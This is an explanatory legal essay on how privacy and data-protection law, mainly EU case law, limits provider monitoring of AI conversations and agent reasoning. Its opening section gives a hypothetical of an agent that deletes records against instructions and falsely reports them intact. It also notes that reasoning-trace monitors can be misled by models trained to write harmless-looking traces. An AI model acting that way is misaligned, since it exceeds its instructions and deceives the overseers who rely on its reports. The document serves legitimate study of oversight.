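# Fundamental-rights law and the monitoring of AI use: what courts are likely to allow

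## What does AI oversight need to watch, and which rights does that touch?

Providers, the companies that run AI models and offer them to users, monitor much of what people type into the models and what the models do in reply. Software does most of this monitoring, and trained staff do some. Providers want to catch people who seek help with serious harm and models that covertly pursue their own aims. Legislatures and courts have long limited such monitoring of letters, telephone calls and emails through guarantees of private correspondence, protection against searches and, in recent decades, rules on personal data.

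How far those limits apply to AI is mostly unsettled, because few courts have ruled on AI monitoring itself. Lawyers in the European Union, the United States, Canada and the wider Council of Europe (a separate organisation of 46 states, with its own human rights court in Strasbourg) therefore argue from judgments about phone records, messaging services and websites. Even strong arguments of this kind are only predictions of what a court would hold.

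### Misuse and scheming

Misuse detection means finding users who try to get an AI system to help with serious harm. Suppose someone asks a chatbot on Monday how to find a former partner's new address, and on Thursday how to silence a common make of door alarm. Each question may have an innocent explanation, such as a parcel to forward or a faulty alarm, but together they may deserve a closer look. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a ChatGPT message that looks harmless alone can belong to a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. To detect such patterns, a provider has to read more messages and keep them for longer, which causes much of the legal difficulty.

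An AI system is scheming when it covertly pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, while appearing to comply. The concern is greatest with agents, models that carry out tasks by sending emails, editing files or running programs. For example, an office agent told to tidy a customer database and delete nothing might delete the records that slow it down, then report that every record is intact. Scheming detection means examining a model's reasoning, actions or internal workings for signs of scheming. In the example, the plan to hide the deletions might appear in the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. An agent that carries on after its user tells it to stop is also a problem, but it is scheming only if it conceals what it is doing.

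The two kinds of detection have different targets but often rely on the same material. The database agent's trace may contain many customers' names and complaints, although nobody suspects the customers of anything.

Neither monitoring user interactions nor monitoring a model's reasoning traces is dependable yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that monitoring user interactions helps developers cut off malicious users, but that some misuse is hard to detect and enforcement can hinder legitimate safety research. It rated monitoring reasoning traces as effective for spotting flawed reasoning but sometimes unreliable, partly because a model trained to write harmless-looking traces can learn to mislead. These findings matter legally because a court reviewing a monitoring law will want to know whether the monitoring works.

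### The rights

In the EU the main text is the Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2016). Article 7 protects private and family life, home and communications. Article 8 protects personal data by requiring anyone who processes it to do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or some other basis in law. It also gives people the right to see the data held about them and have it corrected, and requires supervision by an independent authority. Article 11 protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information without interference by public authority. Monitoring can affect this freedom because people who know that software is reading their questions may decide not to ask them. Article 52 sets the conditions for limiting any of these rights.

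Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty that the Strasbourg court applies, protects private and family life, home and correspondence. The Council of Europe explains that the article covers messages, phone calls and emails. Where a Charter right corresponds to a Convention right, Article 52(3) of the Charter gives it the same meaning and scope, though EU law may provide more protection.

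The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and their houses, papers and effects against unreasonable government searches and seizures. Section 8 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms gives similar protection.

### From scan to report

OpenAI has published one of the fuller accounts of how monitoring works in practice, and the steps it describes are broadly typical.

AI oversight begins with an automated scan. OpenAI uses classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. The scan touches Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter even when it finds nothing. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises on EU bills, collects the case law of the EU's Court of Justice in *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025). The Court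 has held that a limitation of the right can exist even if the information is not sensitive and nobody suffered inconvenience. The only such case in which the Court has found no limitation on private life involved employers who processed salary data for its original purpose. By analogy, a provider that uses a prompt to compute an answer is in a similar position to those employers, but the analogy weakens when the provider searches the same prompt for signs of a crime, because that is a further purpose.

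*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a company's systems can read data its employees cannot, because software has to decrypt the data to scan it. The systems can therefore still read the text when providers answer, as they sometimes do, that no employee sees it.

When the scan finds something, it produces a flag, an automated mark that a conversation or action needs further review. Under EU law a flag is very probably personal data, because the Court of Justice counts opinions and assessments about an identifiable person as personal data. The access and correction rights in Article 8 of the Charter would then apply to it. Even a low error rate would affect many people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in early 2026. If a scan wrongly flagged one user in ten thousand each week, 70,000 people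 would come under suspicion. In the *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) name a low rate of false positives as a goal for research on user monitoring. They also warn that determined users spread their activity over several accounts and disguise it.

Flagged exchanges then go to human review. At OpenAI, trained staff look at the exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and may dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or pass the case up for closer investigation. This is the most obvious intrusion under Article 7, because a stranger is now reading the conversation. EU judges consider how many people have access, and how, when they assess the seriousness of an interference, so internal controls have legal value. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) describes one set of controls: by default no employee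 can read the retained conversations, a small group of approved reviewers may open them through a controlled route (after a flag, for example), and a tamper-proof log records all access.

Monitoring can also involve retention, which means keeping logs after the provider has delivered the service. Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had a promise of no retention. It has since told some of those customers that they may use one of the models, Fable, without retention. Anthropic says it keeps the data because some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its system has flagged the material or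 the law requires the company to keep it.

Storing data limits the right to data protection even if nobody reads it. The EDPS quick guide (2020) treats collection, storage, use and disclosure as separate limitations, each of which needs its own justification. Other parties may also want to read stored logs. In 2025, a US court in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased.

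The provider may then act against the account. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026), a page on content moderation, lists warnings, limits on sharing and loss of access, with a right of appeal. In cases of violence, OpenAI also bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Losing access to a major source of information bears on the freedom that Article 11 protects. But Article 11 is directed at public authorities, so a ban that a company imposes on its own initiative is hard to challenge under it, much harder than one that a state demands.

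The last step is reporting to others. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people. It keeps its criteria flexible because a user may never state the target, means and timing of an attack. In rare cases it alerts the parents of a teenager in acute distress. Disclosure is a separate limitation of the right to data protection. A report to the police also gives the state private text, which makes the Fourth Amendment and Article 8 of the Convention most directly relevant.

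Providers admit that these steps conflict with privacy. *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety* (Whitford, 2026) reports remarks that two company lawyers made on 30 March 2026. Mengyi Xu, product counsel at Anthropic, ranked the conflict between keeping a product safe and protecting its users' privacy among the "hardest questions" in her daily work. Danielle Kehl, senior counsel at OpenAI, said the two issues were converging in policy debates about young people. Both are listed as speakers for a session on AI privacy and security safeguards at the 2026 Global Summit of the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association (IAPP, 2026). Microsoft commits in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), under monitoring and incident response, to keep weighing safety and security goals against legal and privacy considerations, and to favour measures that meet the safety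 goal within existing law and contracts.

A company risks little by making general statements like these. The dispute over retention is better evidence because the companies have money at stake. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic conceded in an August 2026 risk report that its 30-day retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals did not follow. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI, which did not follow, objects that retention demands conflict with many customers' security obligations and with their commitments to the people they serve. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI believes a new technique will let it serve its most advanced models to businesses safely without keeping their data. If OpenAI is right, the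 technique will matter in court as well as in the market because of the test judges apply.

### The proportionality test

A measure can limit a right without violating it. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter a limitation is lawful if it meets all of the following conditions:

1. A law provides for it, in rules clear and precise enough for people to foresee how they will apply.
2. It respects the essence of the right, so that something real is left of it.
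3. It genuinely serves an aim of general interest that the EU recognises, or protects the rights and freedoms of others.
4. It is necessary and proportionate.

Most of the argument is about the fourth condition, which lawyers usually divide into three tests. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it can advance the aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work as well. And it must not be excessive, meaning that the gain must justify the intrusion.

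An imaginary statute might order every provider to scan all conversations for help with bomb-making. Parliament can draft it clearly, and nobody would dispute the aim. Suitability depends on whether the scanner catches bomb-makers trying to avoid it. On necessity, opponents will ask why the state cannot limit the scan to accounts that have already given grounds for suspicion, or why providers must keep logs if another system works without them. The court then has to weigh the intrusion of reading everyone's conversations against the attacks it might prevent.

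That weighing starts with how serious the interference is. The factors the EDPS draws from the judgments include the sensitivity of the data, the number of people with access, whether the data allow precise conclusions about someone's private life, whether the person knows about the processing, and its scale. Several of these make monitoring AI conversations a more serious interference, because people discuss their health, faith and marriages with chatbots, and providers scan on an enormous scale. Published policies and tight access controls count in a provider's favour. No court has yet weighed these factors for a chatbot, but the more serious the interference, the more detailed the rules and safeguards have to be.

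Under the Convention's more compact test, an interference must be in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for one of a list of aims, including national security, public safety, crime prevention and the protection of others' rights. American courts instead ask whether the government carried out a search or seizure and, if so, whether it was reasonable, which ordinarily means that officers needed a warrant.

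### Company choice and state order

All of these guarantees are directed first at the state. Article 51 addresses the Charter to EU institutions and to member states when they implement EU law. Article 8 of the Convention, reproduced in the Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina's *Article 8 of the ECHR*, prohibits interference "by a public authority" unless the conditions are met. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government but does not cover searches that private parties make on their own account. So the same scan of the same conversations can face a constitutional challenge if a statute requires it and avoid one if the company chose to run it.

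European providers must still meet data protection standards. The EDPS stresses that the standards in Article 8 of the Charter bind "the State or any other actor", and ordinary legislation, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies them to companies. A provider that scans voluntarily still needs a lawful basis and a stated purpose, and may process only the data that the purpose requires.

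A single monitoring process can also be partly voluntary and partly required by law. American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review and reporting even for customers whose data it otherwise promises not to retain. American judges have had to consider whether a company that scans while subject to such a reporting duty is still acting on its own account, and the question will arise again with AI.

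### Seven schemes

Governments and companies could combine these steps in many ways. Seven arrangements cover most of what they do now or might plausibly try.

1. State-ordered scanning of all conversations. A law obliges providers to search everything that every user writes. This is general monitoring, the watching of all users' content without a specific reason to suspect any of them, and EU law forbids governments to impose it on many online services.
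2. State-ordered scanning for a few catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons. The software still has to read every conversation, but it flags far fewer. Much depends on whether judges attach more weight to the reading or to the flag.
3. Scanning by the provider's choice. This is the practice that OpenAI describes, and data protection law is its main constraint in Europe.
4. State-ordered retention of logs. The law leaves the scanning alone and requires providers to keep records for a set time. The 2025 order against OpenAI is a limited relative, since it served one lawsuit and created no standing duty.
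5. A duty to report what is found. Providers need not search, but must tell the authorities if they come across certain things, as with child abuse material in the United States.
6. Review of agents' reasoning traces and actions for scheming. The target is the model, and the personal data of users, employees and outsiders comes along with it.
7. Identity and computing-use checks by cloud companies, which rent out the machines on which many AI systems run. A cloud company could verify who its customers are, or watch for unusual patterns in how much computing they use, without reading any text.

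Identity checks on cloud customers seem mild compared with scanning conversations, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics consider them incompatible with privacy regimes. It adds that if cloud companies were to monitor content for customers who run their own models on rented hardware, they might need advances in confidential computing, which keeps data shielded even while a machine processes it. Even then, according to the paper, such monitoring would probably not be legally or commercially viable at the necessary scale.

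## Can EU governments order AI providers to watch every conversation?

EU law forbids governments from ordering general monitoring by online intermediaries, which are companies that carry, store or help people find information that others supply. If an AI provider counts as an intermediary, a member state cannot make it scan every conversation. It is uncertain whether providers count as intermediaries for much of what chatbots do.

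Article 8 of the Digital Services Act (2022), the EU's main law on online services, bans anyone from imposing on intermediaries a general obligation to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to seek out facts or circumstances that point to illegal activity. The ban on general monitoring is not limited to illegal content, which matters for AI because many of the questions that worry safety staff are legal to ask. A government could not avoid the ban by ordering a search for dangerous conversations instead of criminal ones.

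The Act's preamble adds that the ban covers obligations that exist in practice as well as in law, but does not affect monitoring "in a specific case". Most of the litigation has been about how broadly "a specific case" can be interpreted.

Article 8 replaced Article 15 of the 2000 e-Commerce Directive, which imposed the same prohibition on member states. The wording is so similar that the Court of Justice's judgments on Article 15 almost certainly still apply. National parliaments cannot override either provision, but both are ordinary legislation, so the EU legislature could write an exception into a later law. That exception would have to comply with the Charter and the Court's case law on bulk surveillance.

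### From Scarlet to Poland

The leading judgment is *Scarlet v SABAM* (2011), usually called *Scarlet Extended*, from the Court of Justice of the European Union. SABAM, a Belgian company that manages copyright for authors and composers, concluded in 2004 that customers of the internet access provider Scarlet were sharing its members' works over peer-to-peer networks, where users send files directly to one another. A Brussels court ordered Scarlet to make such transfers impossible. To comply, Scarlet would have had to filter all its customers' traffic indefinitely and at its own expense.

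The Court of Justice found that Scarlet would have to pick out the peer-to-peer traffic, find the files that contained SABAM's works, decide which of them users were sharing unlawfully, and block those. This meant actively observing every communication on the network, so the order required general monitoring, which Article 15 prohibits. An AI provider ordered to stop its system from helping with bomb-making would go through much the same steps, because it would have to find the conversations about explosives, decide which were plots rather than chemistry homework, and block those.

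The Court also found that the order failed to strike the fair balance the Charter requires between copyright, on one side, and Scarlet's freedom to conduct its business, its customers' right to data protection and their freedom to receive and impart information, on the other. The filter would analyse all content systematically and collect the internet addresses of people who sent unlawful files. It might also block lawful files, because the lawfulness of a transfer can depend on copyright exceptions that vary between countries. Because this part of the judgment rests on the Charter, it would matter most for an AI service that fell outside Article 8. Its weakness as a precedent is that the filter was meant to protect music royalties, and a court that weighed the same intrusion against the risk of a biological attack might reach a different result.

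Three months later the Court decided *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), in which SABAM wanted the same kind of filter on a social network where members kept pages with blogs, pictures and videos. EDRi's *SABAM vs Netlog*, a campaign group's note on the ruling, put the Belgian membership at around two million and the penalty SABAM sought at €1,000 a day. The outcome was the same as in Scarlet's case, although Netlog stored its users' material and Scarlet only carried it. The Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-360/10* (2012), says that no one can oblige the owner of a social network to install a general filter covering all its users. Netlog is the closer parallel for chatbots because they also store what users write, in long conversation histories.

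The Court allowed more in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019). A Facebook user had posted insults that the Austrian courts found defamatory about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician. The Court of Justice held that a national court may order a host to remove posts identical to one it has already found unlawful, whoever uploads them. The order may also cover equivalent posts, which express essentially the same message in different words, but it must specify what to look for. The differences in wording must not require the host to assess the content itself, so Facebook could leave the search to automated tools.

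To find the copies, Facebook has to run software over everyone's posts, much as Scarlet would have had to run it over everyone's traffic. So since 2019, scanning everyone's material has not been enough to make an order general. How precisely the order defines its target matters more. This helps governments that want to scan for a narrow list of things and weakens the argument that scanning all conversations is unlawful in itself.

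In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), Poland asked the Court to annul part of Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, which makes sites such as YouTube liable for users' uploads unless they make their best efforts to keep out works that rightholders have identified. The article does not mention filters, but the Court accepted that the largest sites had no other practical way to comply, after the EU institutions failed to name one at the hearing. It treated the provision as a limitation of freedom of expression but upheld it because of its safeguards. Rightholders must supply the necessary information, users can complain, and a filter that cannot adequately tell lawful from unlawful uploads is unacceptable. Nor can the law require a site to block material if the site would have to assess it independently to know that it was unlawful, a test the Court took from *Glawischnig-Piesczek*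 and read into the Directive's own clause against general monitoring.

### The test, applied to AI

Together, the later judgments suggest a working test of whether the provider could comply with an order without independently assessing content. No court has applied this test to an AI system, so everything that follows is inference.

Courts would uphold an order to block an image that a court has found illegal, since a provider can match digital fingerprints without judging the picture. They would probably also uphold an order to block a particular bomb-making manual, including lightly edited copies. They probably would not uphold an order to detect "help with biological weapons". To decide whether a question about growing a bacterium is innocent, the provider would have to judge who is asking, what they asked before and what they already know. The question about the door alarm raises the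 same difficulty. Governments therefore tend to have the least power to order monitoring for the patterns that safety teams most want to catch.

A government might respond by supplying the classifier itself, along with the score above which a conversation counts as suspect, so that the provider would run the program without exercising any discretion. This would strengthen the government's case, because the Court has been concerned partly with the burden on the company, and a ready-made program reduces it. But the judgment in *Poland* also protects users from filters that make too many mistakes, and having the government supply the classifier would not make it more accurate. The scheme would still be open to legal challenge, though less clearly so than an order that left the provider to work out what was dangerous.

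An order to watch one named suspect's account for a month is much easier to defend as monitoring in a specific case. The authority would need a power under national or other EU law, because the Digital Services Act does not grant one. Under Article 10 of the Act, an order to hand over information about particular users may cover only what the company has already collected to provide its service and has under its control, so it cannot require the company to collect anything new.

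### Is a chatbot an intermediary?

These rules protect chatbot users only if the Act applies, and Article 2(2) excludes any service that is not an "intermediary service". The Act defines three kinds of intermediary service. A mere conduit transmits information or gives access to a network, as Scarlet did. A caching service stores information briefly to speed up its transmission. A hosting service stores information that a user provides, at that user's request. All three definitions centre on material that comes from users, but a chatbot's replies come from the provider's own model.

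Joan Barata, a law professor interviewed in Jahangir's *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (2025), doubted that ChatGPT fitted any of the three and thought that only some of its features were search in the strict sense. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* also questions whether generating content in response to prompts is an intermediary's activity at all, and notes that such systems were far less prominent when the legislature wrote the definitions in 2022.

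The European Commission took a position on part of the question on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties that come with the label. Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million EU users. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service to come under the EU's most stringent online safety rules.

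The Act defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. The Commission therefore accepted that at least ChatGPT's search function is an intermediary service when it designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and Article 8 should protect people who use that function. OpenAI is unlikely to dispute this. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, reports that OpenAI did not contest the Commission's description of ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

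The courts have not yet confirmed the designation. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which urged the Commission to designate chatbots, acknowledged in February that no court had interpreted the definition of a search engine for generative AI. Other providers can also infer little about their own position from the decision. Before the designation, a Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

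The larger gap concerns conversations in which ChatGPT does not search. Vermeulen and Lemoine read the decision as not designating the chat function separately. They suggest that it may still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess under Article 34. That alone would not make chat an intermediary service, so the ban on general monitoring might still not protect its users.

In practice the two functions are hard to separate. ChatGPT automatically searches the web for about 46 per cent of queries, according to a figure cited in *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026). Someone who asks about fertiliser might get one answer from a live search and the next from the model's training, and Article 8 might cover only the first. A government that wanted to order scanning of the unprotected exchanges would have to explain how the provider could identify them without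 also reading the protected ones.

Lorente and Gardhouse would close the gap by treating both search engines and ChatGPT as hosting services. The Act calls search engines intermediary services but doesn't place them in any of its three categories, and the Council's proposal to list them separately was dropped from the final text. They must therefore belong to one of the three, and hosting fits best because search engines store queries to personalise results. ChatGPT likewise stores prompts, as well as the custom versions that users build and share. The obvious objection is that hosting means storage at the user's request, and people who type a query are asking for an answer. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that the request is implicit, because modern search cannot work as users expect without storing what they enter. They concede that scholars have not reached a consensus.

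Their case is stronger for features that store a user's content, such as last month's conversation or a file uploaded for reuse, because hosting is a natural description of that service. They are less convincing when they argue that a model answering without web access is a kind of search engine because its training has compressed much of the internet into something that works like an index. The definition of a search engine refers to searching websites, which such a model doesn't do.

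A programming interface that processes businesses' prompts and stores nothing afterwards is even further from hosting. It is not a conduit either, because it transforms the customer's text instead of passing it on. Such a service could well fall outside the Act. By contrast, the preamble gives cloud computing as an example of hosting. A company that runs an open model on rented servers may therefore have more protection from state-ordered scanning than one that buys answers from a leading provider.

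If a chatbot or programming interface is outside the Act, a member state has more freedom to order monitoring, though some limits remain. An order to process personal data would very probably fall within the scope of EU law, so the Charter would apply and rights would have to be balanced as they were in *Scarlet Extended*. The e-Commerce Directive also restricts what one member state can demand of online services based in another, whether or not they are intermediaries. In *Google Ireland v KommAustria* (2023) the Court held that Austria could not apply general rules on illegal content to platforms established in Ireland. A provider with its EU base in Dublin could raise the same objection to a French or German law that ordered every chatbot to scan conversations. The directive allows measures against a particular service on grounds such as public security, if certain conditions are met,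 so a government would have to proceed provider by provider.

### Pressure without an order

Services designated as very large also take on duties that push them towards monitoring. Article 34 requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on public security, public health, minors and fundamental rights. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce them, such as changes to content moderation or better internal detection. Independent auditors check compliance, and fines can reach 6 per cent of global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*.

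Critics say that these articles lead to general monitoring without ordering it. Suppose OpenAI's assessment finds that some users seek help with biological weapons. An auditor will ask what the company does about it, and "we scan every conversation" is an easy answer to document. A company that chose to read less would have to prove that its alternative worked just as well, and could face a large fine if it failed. Before the Act, *The Death of 'No Monitoring Obligations'* had already suggested that the e-Commerce Directive's rule against general monitoring could end suddenly.

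Defenders of the Act can point first to its text. The preamble rules out any reading of the Act that would impose a general monitoring obligation. Article 35 leaves the choice of measures to the company and requires it to consider their effect on fundamental rights. Article 34 names private life and data protection among the interests at risk, so a provider that scans everything should list the scanning as a risk in its own assessment. Article 36 lets the Commission demand action for up to three months at a time in a crisis that seriously threatens public security or health, but even then the company chooses the specific measures.

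They can also point to Article 7, which deals with voluntary investigations. Intermediaries are generally not liable for users' illegal content that they do not know about, and companies used to fear that they would lose this protection if they looked for such content. Under Article 7, they do not lose it solely because they search diligently and in good faith. According to the preamble, they should use technology reliable enough to keep errors to a minimum. On this view, the Act gives providers the freedom to scan.

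Article 7 gives AI providers limited protection. It preserves an exemption from liability for material that users supply, but the preamble excludes information the service itself provides, which probably includes most of what a model writes. If a search uncovers illegal content, the company must remove it promptly to stay exempt. Article 7 also provides no lawful basis for processing personal data, because the Act leaves data protection law unchanged.

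The text alone may not decide the matter either, since in *Poland* the Court looked past the wording of the Copyright Directive to what companies would have to do in practice. If the Court took the same approach to Article 35, it would consider whether a provider has a realistic alternative to scanning everyone. AI providers have more alternatives than YouTube had. They can train a model to refuse, remove dangerous material from its training data, or restrict its riskiest abilities to customers whose identity they have checked. As long as the Commission accepts such measures as sufficient, a challenge to Articles 34 and 35 will probably fail. If the Commission fined a provider for not scanning even though the provider had put good alternatives in place, that decision would be much easier to challenge.

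### Russmedia and checks before publication

The Court of Justice has itself put the ban under strain. Its Grand Chamber decided *Russmedia* in December 2025. An unknown person had used a Romanian marketplace site to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. Under the traditional rules for hosts, prompt removal would normally have been enough to shield the site from liability.

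The Court applied data protection law and held that the marketplace was a controller, meaning a party that helps decide why and how personal data are used, partly because its terms let it reuse advertisements for its own purposes. Such a site must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life or health, before publishing them. It must check whether the advertiser is the person described and, if not, refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show explicit consent or another legal ground. The site could not rely on the e-Commerce Directive to avoid these duties, and the Court did not accept that they amounted to general monitoring.

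This is hard to reconcile with the earlier cases. A site must examine every advertisement to find the sensitive ones, and no court has told it in advance which ones are unlawful. Deciding whether a text reveals something about a person's sex life, and whether that person wrote it, looks much like an independent assessment. The Court's answer is that the duty comes from data protection law, which the e-Commerce Directive leaves unaffected. The Digital Services Act contains a similar clause, so the same reasoning probably applies there.

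For AI, the judgment matters most when users publish something, such as a shared conversation or a custom chatbot that names a real person. The harm in *Russmedia* came from publication, and a private exchange with a model isn't published. A government that wanted to catch bomb-makers would also have difficulty relying on the judgment, because it enforces duties meant to protect the people whose data a service handles. But the judgment does show that the Court will accept checks on everything users submit if another EU law requires them, and the EU legislature could draft a scanning law with that in mind.

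### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom is no longer bound by the ban because it has left the EU, and its Online Safety Act 2023 gives the regulator Ofcom powers that the ban would put in doubt. When Ofcom finds that a service has broken certain safety duties, it can require the service to use "proactive technology", software that analyses content or behaviour to detect illegal material, but not on content that users communicate privately. A separate power lets Ofcom order a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material in public or private communications, and terrorist material in public ones, if it considers the order necessary and proportionate. The technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy that a minister has approved. As Parliament passed it, the Act covered search services and services on which users encounter one another's content, so a chatbot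 that offered neither was outside these powers. British judges would review an order under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which still binds the country, and would have to decide whether the scanning was proportionate without a statutory ban to rely on.

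## What do European courts require of bulk scanning and retention?

The ban on general monitoring might not apply to a scanning law, either because a chatbot falls outside the Digital Services Act or because the EU legislature has written an exception. The law would still have to satisfy the proportionality test in the Charter or the European Convention on Human Rights. Judges have worked out how this test applies to mass surveillance in cases about telephone records, airline bookings and tapped cables, none of which involved an AI provider.

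### Keeping records of everyone

In 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London, the EU adopted a directive that required telephone and internet companies to keep their customers' traffic and location data for six months to two years. Such data, often called metadata, show who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what anyone said. Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged the Irish rules as the owner of a mobile phone, and more than 11,000 people challenged the Austrian ones.

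The litigation ended in 2014, when the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) declared the whole directive invalid in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The judges accepted that the records helped investigators and that fighting serious crime was a proper aim. But the directive covered practically the entire European population, including people without even a remote link to crime and people whose communications are subject to professional secrecy. It did not define which crimes were serious enough to justify access. It also did not require a court or independent body to approve requests beforehand, or guarantee that companies would destroy the data when the retention period ended.

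*Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016) largely ended any hope that governments could keep blanket retention by adding better safeguards. Tele2, a Swedish telecoms company, had announced after the 2014 judgment that it would stop keeping records, and the national regulator ordered it to continue. In Britain, the Labour politician Tom Watson and others challenged a law that let the home secretary order companies to keep records for up to a year. The Court held that a state may not require general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. A state may require targeted retention, for example for a group of people or an area that objective evidence links to serious crime. Except in urgent cases, a court or an independent body must approve access to the data first.

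Four years later, in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court ruled on challenges to French and Belgian law brought by the French digital-rights group of that name and others. It confirmed the rule but added exceptions. The most important, which the CJEU's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) lists first, applies when a state faces a serious threat to national security. The Court also let states order companies to keep everyone's IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) for a limited time to fight serious crime, and basic identity details to fight crime of any kind.

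A follow-up judgment in 2024 relaxed the rule on IP addresses. The case concerned a French authority that sends warnings to people who share films and music illegally. Rightholders collect the sharers' IP addresses, and the authority asks internet access companies for the names behind them. The full Court, which sits only in exceptionally important cases, held that a state may require general retention of IP addresses even to fight minor offences, provided that companies keep the addresses separate enough from other data that nobody can combine them to draw precise conclusions about someone's private life. The authority usually needs no prior approval to look up a name. It does need approval when it could link the name to enough information about what the person shared to reveal something intimate, and software alone cannot give that approval.

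A law that made AI providers keep a list of account holders and IP addresses, stored separately from the conversations, would therefore have a fair chance of being upheld. A law that made them keep everyone's conversations would go further than the 2006 directive, because it would cover what people wrote. A government might try to make such a law targeted by requiring providers to keep only conversations about, say, dangerous pathogens. Providers could find those only by searching every conversation, so the dispute would then be about automated analysis rather than retention.

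### Searching everyone's data by software

The French law in *La Quadrature du Net* also let the government make telecoms companies run programs on their networks to look for patterns suggesting a terrorist threat. The programs analysed metadata and did not at first identify anyone. The CJEU still held that this analysis interferes with privacy and data protection, regardless of how the results are used, and is likely to deter people from expressing themselves.

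Because the programs checked every user, the Court allowed them only while the state faced a serious and genuine threat to national security. The criteria had to be specific and reliable enough to identify people under reasonable suspicion of terrorism, and a human had to re-examine each match before anyone acted on it. An assessment for the German Bundestag (2021) concluded that the same limits apply to scanning messages, and that a state therefore could not permanently scan messages for crimes such as the distribution of child abuse images.

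*Ligue des droits humains* (2022) is a more helpful precedent for governments. An EU directive requires airlines to send a national police unit the booking details of every passenger on flights into and out of the EU, including itineraries, contact information, means of payment and baggage. The unit checks these details against watchlists and against criteria meant to identify terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group challenged the system. The CJEU called it "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance but upheld the directive by reading it narrowly.

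The Court has accepted permanent automated screening of millions of people whom nobody suspects, without requiring proof of a particular threat, for travel across the EU's external borders. For flights within the EU, a state needs either a genuine terrorist threat or specific reasons to select certain routes or airports. The data also covered only one part of people's lives, and the directive forbade the processing of sensitive data on matters such as health and religion. A provider could not scan AI conversations on those terms, because users often type such information into them. The Court also read the directive's storage rules narrowly. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the case, describes a cut in the general retention period from five years to six months.

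Human review in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six people the software flagged were false matches. The Court called this number "fairly substantial" but did not find the system unsuitable, because it had also identified some people who did present a risk. The Court added that suitability depended essentially on the human check working properly. A challenger therefore could not defeat an AI scanning law merely by showing that most flags are false, although judges would still consider the number of people wrongly flagged when weighing necessity. A false match also intrudes more on privacy in a chatbot scan than at an airport, because a reviewer has to read a private conversation to discover the mistake.

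The Court requires human reviewers to have clear, objective criteria and to look for discrimination as well as error. They may pass a match to investigators only if something in it supports a reasonable suspicion. If a reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's assessment. The unit must also document its work so that others can check it. A provider that sent unreviewed flags to the police under a state order would fail nearly all of these requirements.

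#### Self-learning systems

The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that this rules out machine learning that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match, which could deprive people of an effective remedy in court.

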